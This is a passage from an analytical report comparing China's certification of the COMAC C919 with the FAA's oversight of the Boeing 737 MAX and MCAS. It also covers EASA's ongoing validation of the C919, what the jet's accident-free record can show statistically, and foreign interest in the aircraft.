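Hong Kong's involvement added useful experience because it has its own aircraft register and oversees airlines with large Boeing and Airbus fleets, so its staff know what foreign operators expect. However, much of the work Hong Kong describes in detail concerns how airlines operate the aircraft, not whether the design meets CCAR-25. Fifteen specialists from the CAAC, Hong Kong, China Eastern and COMAC carried out the crew-training test, so the manufacturer and its first customer helped evaluate the training.

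Hong Kong was not an outside judge either. It took part by invitation, and the CAAC alone issued the type certificate. At the ceremony in November 2022, Hong Kong's director-general of civil aviation, Victor Liu, called large civil aircraft a major national strategy and said that his department "takes much pride in its contribution" to the country's aircraft industry. A Hong Kong official who wrote an unfavourable report would be criticising a national project to the government that runs it, whereas the FAA's observers on the C909 could take such a report back to Washington.

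The three regulators have since made the arrangement more formal. In April 2026 they signed an agreement to cooperate on certifying the C929, which is designed to seat about 290 passengers and fly 12,000 kilometres. On 21 October they held the first type certification meeting in Shanghai, where the Hong Kong delegation settled the working arrangements for a support group, according to The Standard (2026). Hong Kong will thus be involved from an early stage, though it would be a stronger check on the CAAC if it also published its own findings.

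### How the CAAC handles accident investigations

Accident investigations also test a regulator's openness, because they may show that the regulator itself made a mistake. The CAAC certifies aircraft, oversees airlines and investigates accidents. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents separately from the FAA and often criticises it.

On 21 March 2022 a China Eastern Boeing 737-800 crashed in southern China, killing all 132 people on board. ICAO's standards call for a public final report within a year if possible, and otherwise for an interim statement on each anniversary. The CAAC published a short summary of its preliminary findings a month after the crash. In March 2024 it said it had found no faults in the aircraft before take-off and no problem with the crew's qualifications or the weather. It gave no cause and had still not published a final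 report.

Some investigations take longer than two years, and this one may have been unusually difficult. But the CAAC released very little of the evidence outsiders would need to judge whether the delay was justified. The aircraft was American, so the CAAC also had less temptation to protect the manufacturer than it would after a C919 crash.

Foreign investigators would also have a weaker position in a C919 investigation. ICAO's rules entitle the states of design, manufacture, registry and the operator to take part, so the United States, as the Boeing's state of design, could send representatives to China in 2022. If a Chinese airline's C919 crashed in China, all four of these states would be China. Other countries might supply experts, for example on the engines, but none would have an automatic right to take part.

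### What the first 65,000 flights can show

By 15 October 2026 the C919 had carried more than 8.4 million passengers and served 27 cities, according to COMAC's president, Shen Bo. *C919安全运送旅客超840万人次* (王 and 王, 2026) quotes Shen as saying that it carried them "safely", a word missing from Xinhua's English version. No fatal accident is publicly known, and the loss of an airliner on a scheduled flight would be hard to hide. Shen gave no count of less serious incidents, as with the C909.

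Nearly all of this experience is recent. COMAC's slides list just over 290,000 passengers carried by July 2024, when airlines had six aircraft. According to Global Times (2026), the fleet had grown to 43 by the end of September 2026, with each aircraft averaging 3.2 flights a day.

Some of the older C919s have now had their first thorough inspection, known as a C-check. China Southern Airlines completed its first on a C919 in late May 2026, after three weeks and 6,000 hours of labour, according to *China's first C919s get critical 'C-checks' as European regulators watch* (Chen, 2026). Inspectors may find wear or damage that would take years to cause an accident, so a foreign regulator could learn more from the results than from the passenger count.

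We can learn little about fatal accidents from the passenger count. To see why, we first need to estimate the number of flights. Assuming an average of 130 people per flight, 8.4 million passengers amount to about 65,000 flights. This is plausible given the figures in Global Times, since a fleet growing from 32 to 43 aircraft, at 3.2 flights a day each, would have made about 33,000 flights in the first nine months of 2026 alone.

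If every flight has the same probability *p* of a fatal accident, the chance of *n* flights in a row without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is very close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. At the usual 95% confidence level, the highest risk compatible with a clean record is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is almost exactly 3/*n*. For 65,000 flights, that is one fatal accident in about 22,000 flights.

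Western-built jets have recently had about one fatal accident in five million flights, though the exact rate depends on the period and which accidents are counted. The C919's record is therefore consistent with a risk up to about 230 times as high. The table shows how likely it would be to have had no fatal accidents at different levels of risk.

| Risk of a fatal accident per flight | Compared with Western jets | Expected fatal accidents in 65,000 flights | Chance of having had none |
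|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000,000 | The same | 0.013 | 99% |
| 1 in 500,000 | 10 times as high | 0.13 | 88% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 100 times as high | 1.3 | 27% |
| 1 in 22,000 | About 230 times as high | 3 | 5% |

A jet ten times as dangerous as a Boeing or Airbus would very probably have the same spotless record today. The reasons to expect the C919 to be much safer than the upper bound come from its design rather than its record. Its engines have Western certificates, and COMAC used established methods.

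The C919 would need a record of 15 million flights without a fatal accident to show, at the same confidence level, that it is as safe as Western jets. Chinese airlines made 4,197 C919 flights in August 2026. At that rate, reaching 15 million would take about 300 years. With ten times as many flights, it would still take about 30.

Under the Chinese rule that Zhao cites, a catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", which regulators generally take to mean about once in a billion flight hours. COMAC's prototypes flew about 6,000 hours, and the airlines have added perhaps 130,000. No manufacturer can fly enough hours to demonstrate that rate, so engineers calculate it by listing the ways each system can fail, estimating how often each failure will happen, and looking for any single cause that could disable several systems at once. If they miss a cause or assume that pilots will react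 faster than they do, the estimate can be badly wrong even if the aircraft flies without trouble for years. A second regulator can look for such mistakes only if it has access to the analysis.

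## The Boeing 737 MAX and the FAA's oversight of an American manufacturer

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and EASA, the CAAC and other regulators then approved it. A mistaken assumption in a safety analysis contributed to two crashes of the jet, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing is a private company, unlike COMAC, but it is the only American maker of large airliners and one of the country's biggest exporters, so the FAA was also judging a company that its own government wanted to succeed.

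The MAX is the fourth generation of the 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967. In 2012 Boeing applied to amend the existing type certificate instead of seeking a new one. It therefore had to show compliance only for its changes and the areas they affected, and some of the requirements still dated from 1967. Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which was a selling point for airlines. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training.

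### How MCAS changed during development

The MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, and they made the nose rise too easily in some manoeuvres. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

At first, MCAS activated only in tight turns at high speed, which airline pilots almost never make. It needed two signals, a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and a high g-force, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Flight tests showed that the jet handled unacceptably near a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees because the stabiliser has to move further at low speed to have the same effect. It also dropped the g-force condition, since a low-speed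 stall involves no high g-force. As a result, a false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor could trigger the stronger version, even though the jet had two sensors.

Boeing officials mentioned the MCAS software to the FAA at meetings in 2012 and 2013 but concentrated on the engines and other changes, Insurance Journal (2020) reported. FAA staff who took part in the flight tests knew about later changes to MCAS, but according to Courthouse News, the certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training told government auditors that they did not.

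After the crashes, the FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel with members from NASA and nine foreign regulators, including the CAAC. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that the certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment never described the extension of MCAS to low speeds. Information about MCAS was scattered over several documents, and the panel concluded that even together they would not have shown FAA engineers which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser.

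In early 2016 Boeing took the MCAS software out of the draft manual for flight crews. The FAA board that decided how much training pilots needed was therefore not fully aware of what the software did. In a settlement with the Justice Department in January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived this board about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of the two, and a jury later acquitted him.

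### What the FAA delegated to Boeing's staff

The FAA had authorised a unit inside Boeing to make findings of compliance on its behalf. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the FAA at first let this unit accept about 40 percent of the certification plans for the MAX. By 2016 the share had reached 87 percent, including the plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The FAA initially kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own engineers, but later delegated those too.

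The panel was concerned that the FAA had too few people to supervise delegation, though it did not object to delegation itself. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 staff, and the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. The office was responsible for five families of Boeing airliners and had to make the FAA's own findings as well as check Boeing's.

The delegated engineers worked for Boeing but were supposed to make decisions as the FAA would. The panel found signs of undue pressure on them, and Boeing's procedures required them to try to resolve problems internally before going to the FAA. The panel believed that direct FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design.

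That belief is correct only if FAA managers listen to their own engineers, which they did not always do. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a dispute over whether debris from a broken engine could cut the cable that controls the MAX's rudder. At least 18 FAA officials, including 13 technical experts, advised against accepting Boeing's argument that the design met FAA rules, but senior managers overruled them. The rudder cable played no part in the crashes, but the dispute suggests that keeping more decisions inside the FAA would not have been enough.

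### The assumption that pilots would react in four seconds

In its safety analysis, Boeing assumed that a pilot would need one second to recognise that MCAS had activated by mistake and three to react. MCAS moves the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in those four seconds it would move it about 1.1 degrees, which a pilot should be able to counter. If the pilot did not respond, MCAS would run for about nine seconds in total and move the stabiliser 2.5 degrees. It could also start again five seconds after a pilot had corrected it.

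The assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault to expect. The Joint Authorities Technical Review could not find any study that supported the figure. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took much longer, even when they expected something to go wrong.

The analysis had a second weakness. Boeing classed a false activation as "hazardous", which limits its probability to one in ten million (10⁻⁷) per flight hour. To meet that limit, the analysis included a factor of 10⁻³ for the chance that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its flight envelope. This allowed the failure itself to occur as often as once in 10,000 flight hours (10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷). The panel objected that the guidance behind the 10⁻³ was meant for choosing flight tests, not for this kind of calculation.

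Boeing also never assessed MCAS against section 25.1302, the human-factors rule that reportedly led COMAC to re-evaluate the C919's flight deck. The FAA apparently held a Chinese jet to a standard it had not fully applied to an American one.

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with a newly fitted sensor that gave false readings. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, recognised what to do, and the crew cut the electric power to the stabiliser. The captain later reported some of the warnings but not that the crew had cut the power. The next day another crew took off in the same aircraft and countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

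The FAA then ordered airlines to add a procedure for a runaway stabiliser to the flight manual, and Boeing began to revise the software. In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the jet keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 a false sensor reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

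Pilots might have recognised the fault sooner if an alert had shown that the two sensors disagreed. But DeFazio and Larsen, the Democratic chairs of the House inquiry, wrote that this alert did not work on more than 80 percent of MAX aircraft, and that Boeing had concealed this from the FAA and airlines for over a year. Critics also questioned Lion Air's maintenance and the pilots' abilities, which may have contributed, but an airliner has to be safe with ordinary crews and occasional maintenance mistakes.

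### Why foreign validation missed the flaw

EASA, the CAAC and the Canadian and Brazilian regulators had all validated the MAX before the first crash. They relied largely on the FAA's findings, and none of them caught the flaw in MCAS.

Foreign regulators did notice some related issues. EASA noted in its validation of the 737 MAX that the electric trim switches on the pilots' control columns could not fully trim the jet in some conditions, so pilots might have to turn a wheel by hand. Brazil's regulator listed MCAS among the differences that pilots had to learn about. Neither regulator seems to have asked what would happen if a single sensor failed.

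It is understandable that foreign regulators missed the problem with MCAS, because a validation concentrates on features that the second regulator already knows to be unusual. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought MCAS should have counted as a novelty, but the certification documents did not present it as one. Even the FAA's engineers, who had better access to Boeing, had missed its importance. A foreign regulator could have found the problem only by asking for the full safety analysis of a function that seemed minor.

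Validation is thus a weaker check than the number of approvals suggests, because five certificates that rest on the same misunderstanding are little better than one. EASA has since looked more closely at foreign designs, including the C919, so its slow validation of that jet does not necessarily mean that it distrusts only China.

### The groundings and the return to service

The CAAC was the first regulator to ground the MAX, on 11 March 2019, the day after the Ethiopian crash. It pointed out that both MAXs that had crashed were nearly new and went down soon after take-off. Li Jian, a deputy head of the CAAC, said it had taken the lead because Boeing and the FAA were having difficulty deciding. The order was expensive for Chinese airlines, which had nearly 100 MAXs, about a quarter of the world's fleet.

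The FAA told other regulators the same day that the jet was airworthy, and on 12 March it still saw no basis for grounding it. It grounded the jet on 13 March, after satellite data and evidence from the crash site linked the two accidents.

| Regulator | Grounded the MAX | Cleared it again |
|---|---|---|
| China (CAAC) | 11 March 2019 | 2 December 2021 |
| Indonesia | 11 March 2019 | December 2021 |
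| Singapore | 12 March 2019 | September 2021 |
| European Union (EASA) | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| United States (FAA) | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 |

The CAAC was right to ground the jet, and the FAA, which knew the aircraft best, was late to do so. It was natural to suspect a political motive, since China and the United States were in a trade dispute at the time, but regulators in countries with no such dispute grounded the jet within two days on much the same evidence.

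Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors and to activate only once per event. The FAA also required the simulator training that Boeing had tried to avoid. Other regulators no longer treated the FAA's approval as sufficient, at least for this aircraft. EASA ran its own review and test flights before clearing the jet, and asked Boeing to develop a third source of angle-of-attack data.

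### Whether China delayed its clearance to help the C919

The CAAC cleared the MAX more than a year after the FAA did. Some observers therefore suspected that China was delaying to gain leverage, perhaps to get Western approval of the C919.

The CAAC gave safety reasons and set three conditions: regulators had to approve the design changes, pilots had to receive full training, and the accident investigations had to reach clear conclusions that the changes addressed. Boeing flew a MAX to China for validation flights in August 2021, and the CAAC declared the changes adequate in a directive that December.

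The table above gives the CAAC's reasons some support. Singapore cleared the jet only three months before China did, and Indonesia, which had no airliner to promote, cleared it in the same month as China. There is also no sign that China got anything for the C919 in return for clearing the MAX. The CAAC gave up any leverage the grounding gave it ten months before it certified the C919, and the FAA did not approve the C919 then or later.

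The CAAC was flexible about the third condition, however. It cleared the jet a year before Ethiopia published its final accident report in December 2022. Even after the clearance, Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023, and Boeing did not resume deliveries to them until January 2024. Covid restrictions had left the airlines with more aircraft than they needed, which could account for most of the first delay. The delay in deliveries is more suspicious, because by January 2024 the same design had been carrying passengers in China for a year.

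The evidence for the C919 claim is therefore weak for the clearance itself. It is more plausible that China used the MAX more broadly as trade leverage, especially with the deliveries, but the known facts do not establish this. China's airlines hardly needed the jets at the time, so China could also be cautious without causing them much difficulty. The CAAC may therefore have been motivated by both caution and trade leverage, since the two did not conflict.

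### Bad rules or a captured regulator

The reviews of the MAX largely agree on what happened but describe it differently. The House committee's report, written by Democratic staff, blamed "regulatory capture", meaning the FAA had come to serve the company it was supposed to regulate. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure and a culture of concealment among the main factors in the report. AJOT, a transport trade journal, quoted two senior Republicans on the committee, who stressed that the FAA had followed its process and relied on assumptions that now needed re-evaluation.

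The Department of Transportation's inspector general also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but identified weaknesses throughout it, including that the Boeing staff who acted on the FAA's behalf were not independent enough. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA had correctly applied the rule for changed designs, but that the rule did not require anyone to examine how all the changes interacted. In its view, a complex aircraft can comply with every regulation and still be unsafe.

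Weak rules probably explain most of the MCAS failure, because FAA engineers never understood the software and so could not have been pressured into ignoring its danger. Capture better explains cases in which they did understand a problem. Besides the rudder cable, the House committee describes a case in which Boeing removed some lightning protection from the wings of its 787. The FAA's oversight office rejected the change in February 2019, but FAA managers reversed the decision a week later, after Boeing appealed.

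This kind of influence continued after the crashes. A Senate Commerce Committee staff report, based partly on whistleblowers' accounts, found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's recertification tests of how pilots reacted to an MCAS failure in a simulator.

### The 2020 law and the MAX 10

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can act without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each engineer who makes findings on its behalf, and it can fine a company that interferes with their work. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026) notes that the law also added requirements for documenting safety assessments and evaluating human factors.

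On 20 October 2026 the FAA certified the MAX 10, the largest version of the jet. CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026) calls it the first commercial aircraft certified to the full extent of the law, but Mediafax's *Boeing 737 MAX 10 primește aprobarea pentru zboruri comerciale* (2026) reports that the FAA had approved the smaller MAX 7 in August.

Even the full law contains a concession to Boeing. It originally barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022, and the 737's flight deck doesn't have one. When the MAX 7 and MAX 10 were about to miss the deadline, Congress exempted them. In return, it required safety improvements for the whole MAX fleet, including better angle-of-attack data, which EASA had pressed for. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the MAX 10's approval triggers these requirements.

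The FAA didn't rush to certify the MAX 10, despite commercial pressure from 1,555 orders, more than 30 percent of the MAX order book. Certification took five years and four months from the first flight in June 2021, almost as long as for the C919, although the MAX 10 is only a longer version of an existing aircraft. As with the C919, the delay doesn't prove that the regulator was strict, since Boeing also had to redesign a part of the engine anti-icing system that could overheat. But in January 2024, after public criticism, Boeing withdrew a request to exempt the MAX 7 from the relevant safety rules. Before the crashes, it might have expected less resistance to such a request.

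The FAA has not yet fixed one of the underlying problems, the rule for changed designs that let Boeing certify the MAX piece by piece. By June 2026 it had completed 12 of the inspector general's 14 recommendations from 2021, but updating that rule was one of the two still open.

### What became public, and what might in China

Outsiders can make these criticisms because so much evidence about the MAX is public. The House committee received about 600,000 pages of records, held five hearings and published transcripts of its interviews. The inspector general published a timeline and an audit. Indonesia and Ethiopia investigated the crashes, so neither Boeing nor the FAA controlled the accident reports. The foreign members of the joint review, including those from the CAAC, spent two weeks examining Boeing's compliance documents.

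Most of this information came out too late to prevent the second crash. The FAA's estimate of 15 more accidents became public only in December 2019, nine months after the Ethiopian crash. According to the joint review, restrictions on information from the accident investigations hampered its work, and the Senate Commerce Committee staff concluded that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed the inspector general. The FAA was not especially open, and the information came out because Congress, the courts and foreign investigators could demand it and because employees were willing to talk.

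A similar failure by the CAAC would be much harder to expose. China has no opposition party that could use a legislative inquiry to embarrass the government, and the CAAC itself would investigate a C919 crash in China. If a foreign airline's C919 crashed outside China, the country where the plane crashed would lead the investigation, as Indonesia and Ethiopia did with the MAX. Exports would therefore give outsiders a better chance of learning about a flaw, though only after an accident.

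This difference affects how far one regulator can rely on another. After the MAX, EASA knew which parts of the FAA's process had failed and could check those parts more carefully on the next American aircraft. If the CAAC had made a comparable mistake on the C919, a foreign regulator would have no record of what had failed and would have to look for the mistake itself.

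## Europe's validation of the C919 and its acceptance elsewhere

EASA has been reviewing the C919 for several years, and by early December 2026 it had neither approved nor rejected the jet. In April 2025 its executive director, Florian Guillermet, expected the review to take another three to six years, which would put a European certificate between 2028 and 2031. COMAC appears never to have applied to the FAA. No foreign airline flies the C919, though Air China now flies it to Mongolia.

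### The application and the restart in 2023

COMAC first sought European approval in 2019, the year the EU and China signed their aviation agreement, but the pandemic interrupted the work. *China’s homegrown 737 competitor has to wait a while* (Lim, 2024) takes these dates from a Reuters interview with Luc Tytgat, then EASA's acting head. COMAC restarted its bid in November 2023 and asked EASA to finish by 2026. Tytgat did not commit to that date. He said the plane was too new for EASA to know how difficult the work would be, and that his staff would first have to familiarise themselves with it again.

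Guillermet gave a slightly different chronology to the French magazine L'Usine Nouvelle. According to Aviación al Día (2025), he said that formal work with COMAC had begun in 2021 and that two of the roughly four years since then had been fully productive. The two accounts are compatible if EASA and COMAC stayed in touch during the pandemic but got little done until 2023.

In a third version, the airline-data service ch-aviation reported from the same interview that COMAC had not yet formally applied to EASA. This is harder to reconcile with the other versions. Other accounts of the interview don't mention it, and Guillermet was already discussing which tests remained. The most likely explanation is a misunderstanding about what counts as a formal application.

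The exact date matters less than in most programmes because the European standards that apply are those of October 2010, when COMAC applied to the CAAC.

### EASA's four steps

EASA certifies an aircraft in four steps. First, the manufacturer presents the design and EASA settles the certification basis. Second, they agree on the means of compliance and on what EASA will examine for itself. In the third step, usually the longest, EASA reviews the evidence of compliance, including results from its own test flights. Fourth, EASA resolves the remaining issues and grants the certificate.

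In the second step of a validation, EASA decides how much of the first regulator's work to rely on. EASA has long experience with the FAA's work on Boeing jets, but the C919 is the first Chinese airliner it has reviewed.

### Three to six more years

COMAC had said it was aiming for European certification in 2025, according to Business Recorder's version of Reuters' report of the interview. That was a year earlier than it had requested when it restarted the bid. Guillermet said EASA had officially told COMAC that 2025 was impossible. EASA still had to check the design and some components and conduct test flights, according to AviTrader's *EASA*. Guillermet nevertheless had "no doubt" that COMAC would succeed.

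It is hard to say whether three to six years is slow, because the two usual comparisons differ widely. Aviación al Día notes that certifying a commercial aircraft typically takes five to eight years. AvioRadar's *EASA certification for China's C919 still 3-6 years away*, which draws on Aviation Week, says validation under a bilateral agreement can take about six months. The longer figure covers a complete certification, while the shorter one covers a partial review between regulators that have worked together for a long time.

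Counted from the restart in November 2023, the validation would take about four and a half to seven and a half years by Guillermet's estimate. EASA thus expected to spend nearly as long validating an aircraft that China had already certified as a regulator normally spends certifying a new one. This suggests that EASA could not rely much on the CAAC, although COMAC may also need some of the time to prepare its evidence or change the aircraft.

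### The European pilots in Shanghai

Two EASA test pilots flew a C919 from Shanghai's Pudong airport in November 2025. HK01's *挑戰波音空巴 中國商飛C919獲歐洲試飛肯定* quotes an unnamed source who said the jet performed well and was safe, apart from some early problems that needed adjustment. The company had also invited foreign pilots who worked for Chinese airlines to fly the C919 simulator and help COMAC communicate with EASA.

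According to the same news report, EASA was satisfied with a first round of checks on how the crew works with the aircraft, but the checks revealed software problems that needed small corrections. These problems may be related to section 25.1302, the human-factors rule for flight decks, though none of the sources identifies the rule involved. Section 25.1302 has been in EASA's standards since 2007, so it applies to the C919 despite the early date of COMAC's application.

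By April 2026 EASA's technicians and pilots were staying in Shanghai almost permanently, the South China Morning Post reported. They wanted more test flights, and the CAAC had asked airlines to lend some of their best pilots to help. In *Οι δοκιμές της ΕΕ για το κινεζικό επιβατικό αεροσκάφος C919 επιταχύνονται*, a detailed Greek version of the article, Βασιλούδης also reports that EASA had visited the factory where COMAC assembles the jet.

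Several other outlets carried the story, but they repeated the same article and so don't independently confirm it. But 聯合新聞網's *傳歐盟人員長駐上海測試 C919認證進展受關注* also reports that sources at COMAC confirmed the account to Guancha, a Chinese news site.

COMAC and the airlines also gave EASA operating and maintenance data, including results from the first C919s' A and B checks, which are lighter routine inspections, according to Air Data News. The first C-checks, which are much more thorough, came due in 2026. Airlines typically do these every 18 to 24 months, or after 4,000 to 6,000 flight hours or flights. Chen reported in June that the results were expected to help convince EASA of the jet's long-term airworthiness.

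Maintenance data can show whether parts wear as COMAC predicted, which prototypes can't show because they fly too little, but it can't replace the safety analysis. Because the data comes from COMAC and its state-owned customers, it is more useful if EASA can also inspect some of the aircraft.

In July 2026 two unnamed sources told Chen that the European pilots had found "no major hardware risks" and were finishing their flights. They said the pilots had pushed the jet "to extremes", with deliberate stalls and spins. European rules require stall tests for a large airliner but not spins, so the sources may have been describing the flights loosely.

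This is good news for COMAC but not an approval. EASA did not make the statement, and its pilots' impressions are only part of the evidence. The word "hardware" also excludes software, where earlier checks had found problems. The sources cautioned that the end of the flights did not mean certification was imminent. Swissinfo's *La EASA intensifica pruebas del C919 con presencia permanente en Shanghái* explained in April that analysis and document checks still have to follow.

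### The position in December 2026

EASA was still validating the C919 on 20 November 2026, according to a review of COMAC's business abroad published that day by Wu Yunzhe of the consultancy Tianlux (*Beyond Western Validation*, Wu 2026). *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步* (于 2026), published by Guancha on 1 December, listed the aircraft's milestones, and the only type certificate it mentioned was the Chinese one. A Chinese news site would be unlikely to omit a European certificate, so EASA had probably not issued one by then.

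A Chinese engine, the CJ-1000A, could complicate European approval of the C919, according to an article by 于. The C919 now uses the LEAP-1C, made by a joint venture of America's GE Aerospace and France's Safran. The CAAC may certify the Chinese engine in 2027 or 2028. It would then have to certify the C919 with the new engine, because the change affects structural loads, airflow over the wing and the flight controls.

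A European certificate for the current C919 would not cover the version with the new engine, and EASA would have to approve the engine too. COMAC could receive its European certificate at about the time Chinese airlines begin to take delivery of a version EASA has not reviewed. Foreign buyers could still order the jet with LEAP engines, if COMAC can get enough of them.

### The missing American application

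There is no good evidence that COMAC ever applied for FAA certification of the C919. Aviación al Día writes that it had not applied by April 2025 and attributes this to tensions between China and the United States. In January 2026, HK01 reported the same, citing several trade publications. Another Air Data News article from that month says that COMAC has "largely avoided" American validation. These accounts may share sources, but no report contradicts them.

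COMAC probably once expected an American review, since it reportedly re-evaluated the flight deck in 2018 to meet an FAA requirement that the CAAC did not impose.

The FAA has been able to accept an application for the C919 since it signed the 2017 procedures with the CAAC, but it normally wants to see market interest first. No American airline has ordered the jet, so an application might make little progress even if relations were good.

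COMAC may also have decided that one Western certificate is enough. Zhang Zhonglin, a Chinese aviation commentator, told Guancha that EASA's approval carries as much weight as the FAA's. In HK01's *EASA試飛只是開始 為什麼C919一定要拿到這張歐洲適航證？*, he writes that there is no longer any hope of an American certificate. Zhang is an outsider, but his opinion fits what COMAC has done. The FAA seems never to have received an application for the C919, so it would be wrong to say it rejected the aircraft.

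### Why the European validation has taken so long

The best-documented reason for the delay is that EASA became involved late. When the EU-China agreement took effect in September 2020, the C919 had been flying for more than three years. The CAAC authorised the certification flights two months later, and they ended in July 2022. EASA and COMAC were making little progress during those years, so EASA can have watched few of the tests on which the CAAC relied. It has apparently had to work from the test reports and ask for new flights.

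The pandemic accounts for part of this, as Tytgat said. But China reopened its borders in January 2023, and COMAC did not restart its bid until November. The pandemic also can't explain why another two years passed before EASA's pilots flew the jet. EASA had to complete the first two steps in that time. HK01's source said the riskier part of the work had also been delayed in 2025, but gave no reason.

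EASA also lacked experience with COMAC, and the CAAC had no record with it on airliners. Tytgat described the plane as too new to judge. Guillermet thought that China still lacked industrial maturity in building aircraft, according to Aviacionline's *Paciencia, COMAC*. In Jennings and Xu's *China's C919 stuck on tarmac in Europe as certification timeline extended*, the aviation analyst Li Hanming called the regulator's scepticism "definitely normal".

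Guillermet said that COMAC was sharing all the necessary information. Because COMAC had prepared its evidence for the CAAC, its documents may have been incomplete or it may have withheld some, but this is conjecture. Even a cooperative manufacturer may have to rewrite its analysis if EASA wants a different method or a clearer link between a test and a requirement.

The 737 MAX crashes are another plausible reason for the C919's timetable. COMAC restarted its bid well after the two crashes, when EASA was already examining foreign designs more closely. But neither Tytgat nor Guillermet is known to have cited the MAX as a reason, and EASA would have scrutinized a first Chinese airliner closely anyway.

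Politics is the most popular explanation in China and the one with the least evidence. ChinaTravelNews' *EU to certify China's C919 in 3-6 years* (2025) called the timetable a "tactical delay" in its headline. Zhang mentions Chinese internet users who think the EU wants something in exchange for the certificate. He regards safety as the main purpose of certification but argues that governments also use it to protect their industries. One of his examples is the American ban on supersonic flight over land, which hurt the Concorde. The ban shows that a government can write rules with a rival's aircraft in mind, but it isn't evidence that EASA is doing so.

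Two of the sources for the April report also believed that politics could delay the certificate, arguing that the C919 had already proved its safety in service and had important Western parts. But the jet had made far too few flights to prove that it was as safe as a Boeing or an Airbus, so EASA had good reason to keep testing. The sources also thought that Chinese orders for more than 200 Airbus A320s since 2025 might help, but there is no evidence yet that Europe links the orders to the certificate.

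The dates so far give little support to the political explanation. If the EU wanted to hold back the certificate, it would have little reason to send pilots to live in Shanghai, because their work brings a decision closer. Delaying at the last step would work better, since EASA has no deadline and can keep an issue open. The political explanation will be more convincing if COMAC answers every technical question and EASA still doesn't issue the certificate.

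Weak demand in Europe may explain why nobody has rushed the approval. Tytgat said that no European airline had asked EASA to speed it up. COMAC also has more buyers than aircraft. According to Air Data News, it delivered 16 C919s in 2025 and had more than 300 firm orders from China's three largest airlines. At that rate, those orders alone would take about 19 years to fill. COMAC has therefore lost few sales to the delay so far, though this will change if it builds aircraft faster. There is no sign that EASA slowed its work because demand was weak.

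Late involvement and unfamiliarity are together enough to explain most of the delay, though a regulator with good technical reasons to be slow can also have political ones.

### From Beijing to Ulaanbaatar

In August 2026 Air China began flying the C919 daily from Beijing to Ulaanbaatar, Mongolia. Euronews' *Can China’s C919 jet take on Boeing and Airbus?* (2026) reported the jet's first international flight on 12 August. Air China already flew the C909 there from Hohhot, so Ulaanbaatar became the first foreign city with regular service by both jets, according to Wu.

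Air China's route from Beijing to Ulaanbaatar needed no Western approval because the aircraft stay on the Chinese register. Chinese airlines could fly the C919 to other nearby countries on the same basis. The route is only about 1,200 kilometres long, so Air China can easily bring a faulty aircraft home or send parts from Beijing.

Such routes let COMAC and the airlines practise supporting the jet abroad, but they don't give COMAC any foreign customers. They are also little evidence of what the Mongolian regulator thinks of the design, which it did not have to approve.

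### What foreign airlines and lessors want

Wu writes that the C909 is the only COMAC aircraft foreign airlines have put into service so far. Several countries have shown interest in the C919, but each still has to take at least one important step before a local airline can fly it.

| Country | Interest so far | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Brunei | GallopAir's 2023 plans with COMAC included the C919 | Delivery of an aircraft |
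| Thailand | Memorandum with the CAAC in November 2026 on accepting Chinese-approved products | A decision on the C919 and an airline order |
| Nigeria | The regulator's head said in September 2025 that it was considering certification | Certification and an airline order |
| Laos | Reports that it was considering a purchase | An order |
| Malaysia | Interest from Malaysia Airlines' parent group | Preferably, Western certification |

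Brunei's case shows that a regulator's goodwill may not be enough to bring Chinese jets into service. 聯合新聞網 reports that in 2025 Brunei became the first country in Southeast Asia to accept the C919's certification. Wu says only that it accepted the C909. Both could be right if Brunei recognised Chinese certificates in general and then approved the C909 separately. Either way, three years after GallopAir announced plans to fly Chinese jets, it is not among the foreign operators Wu lists. Its failure to begin flying them may have more to do with money or organisation than with certification.

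The Thai memorandum could matter more because Thailand has a much larger aviation market. Wu notes that such agreements give applicants a clearer path but leave the final decision to the national authority. Thailand has therefore not committed to accepting the C919.

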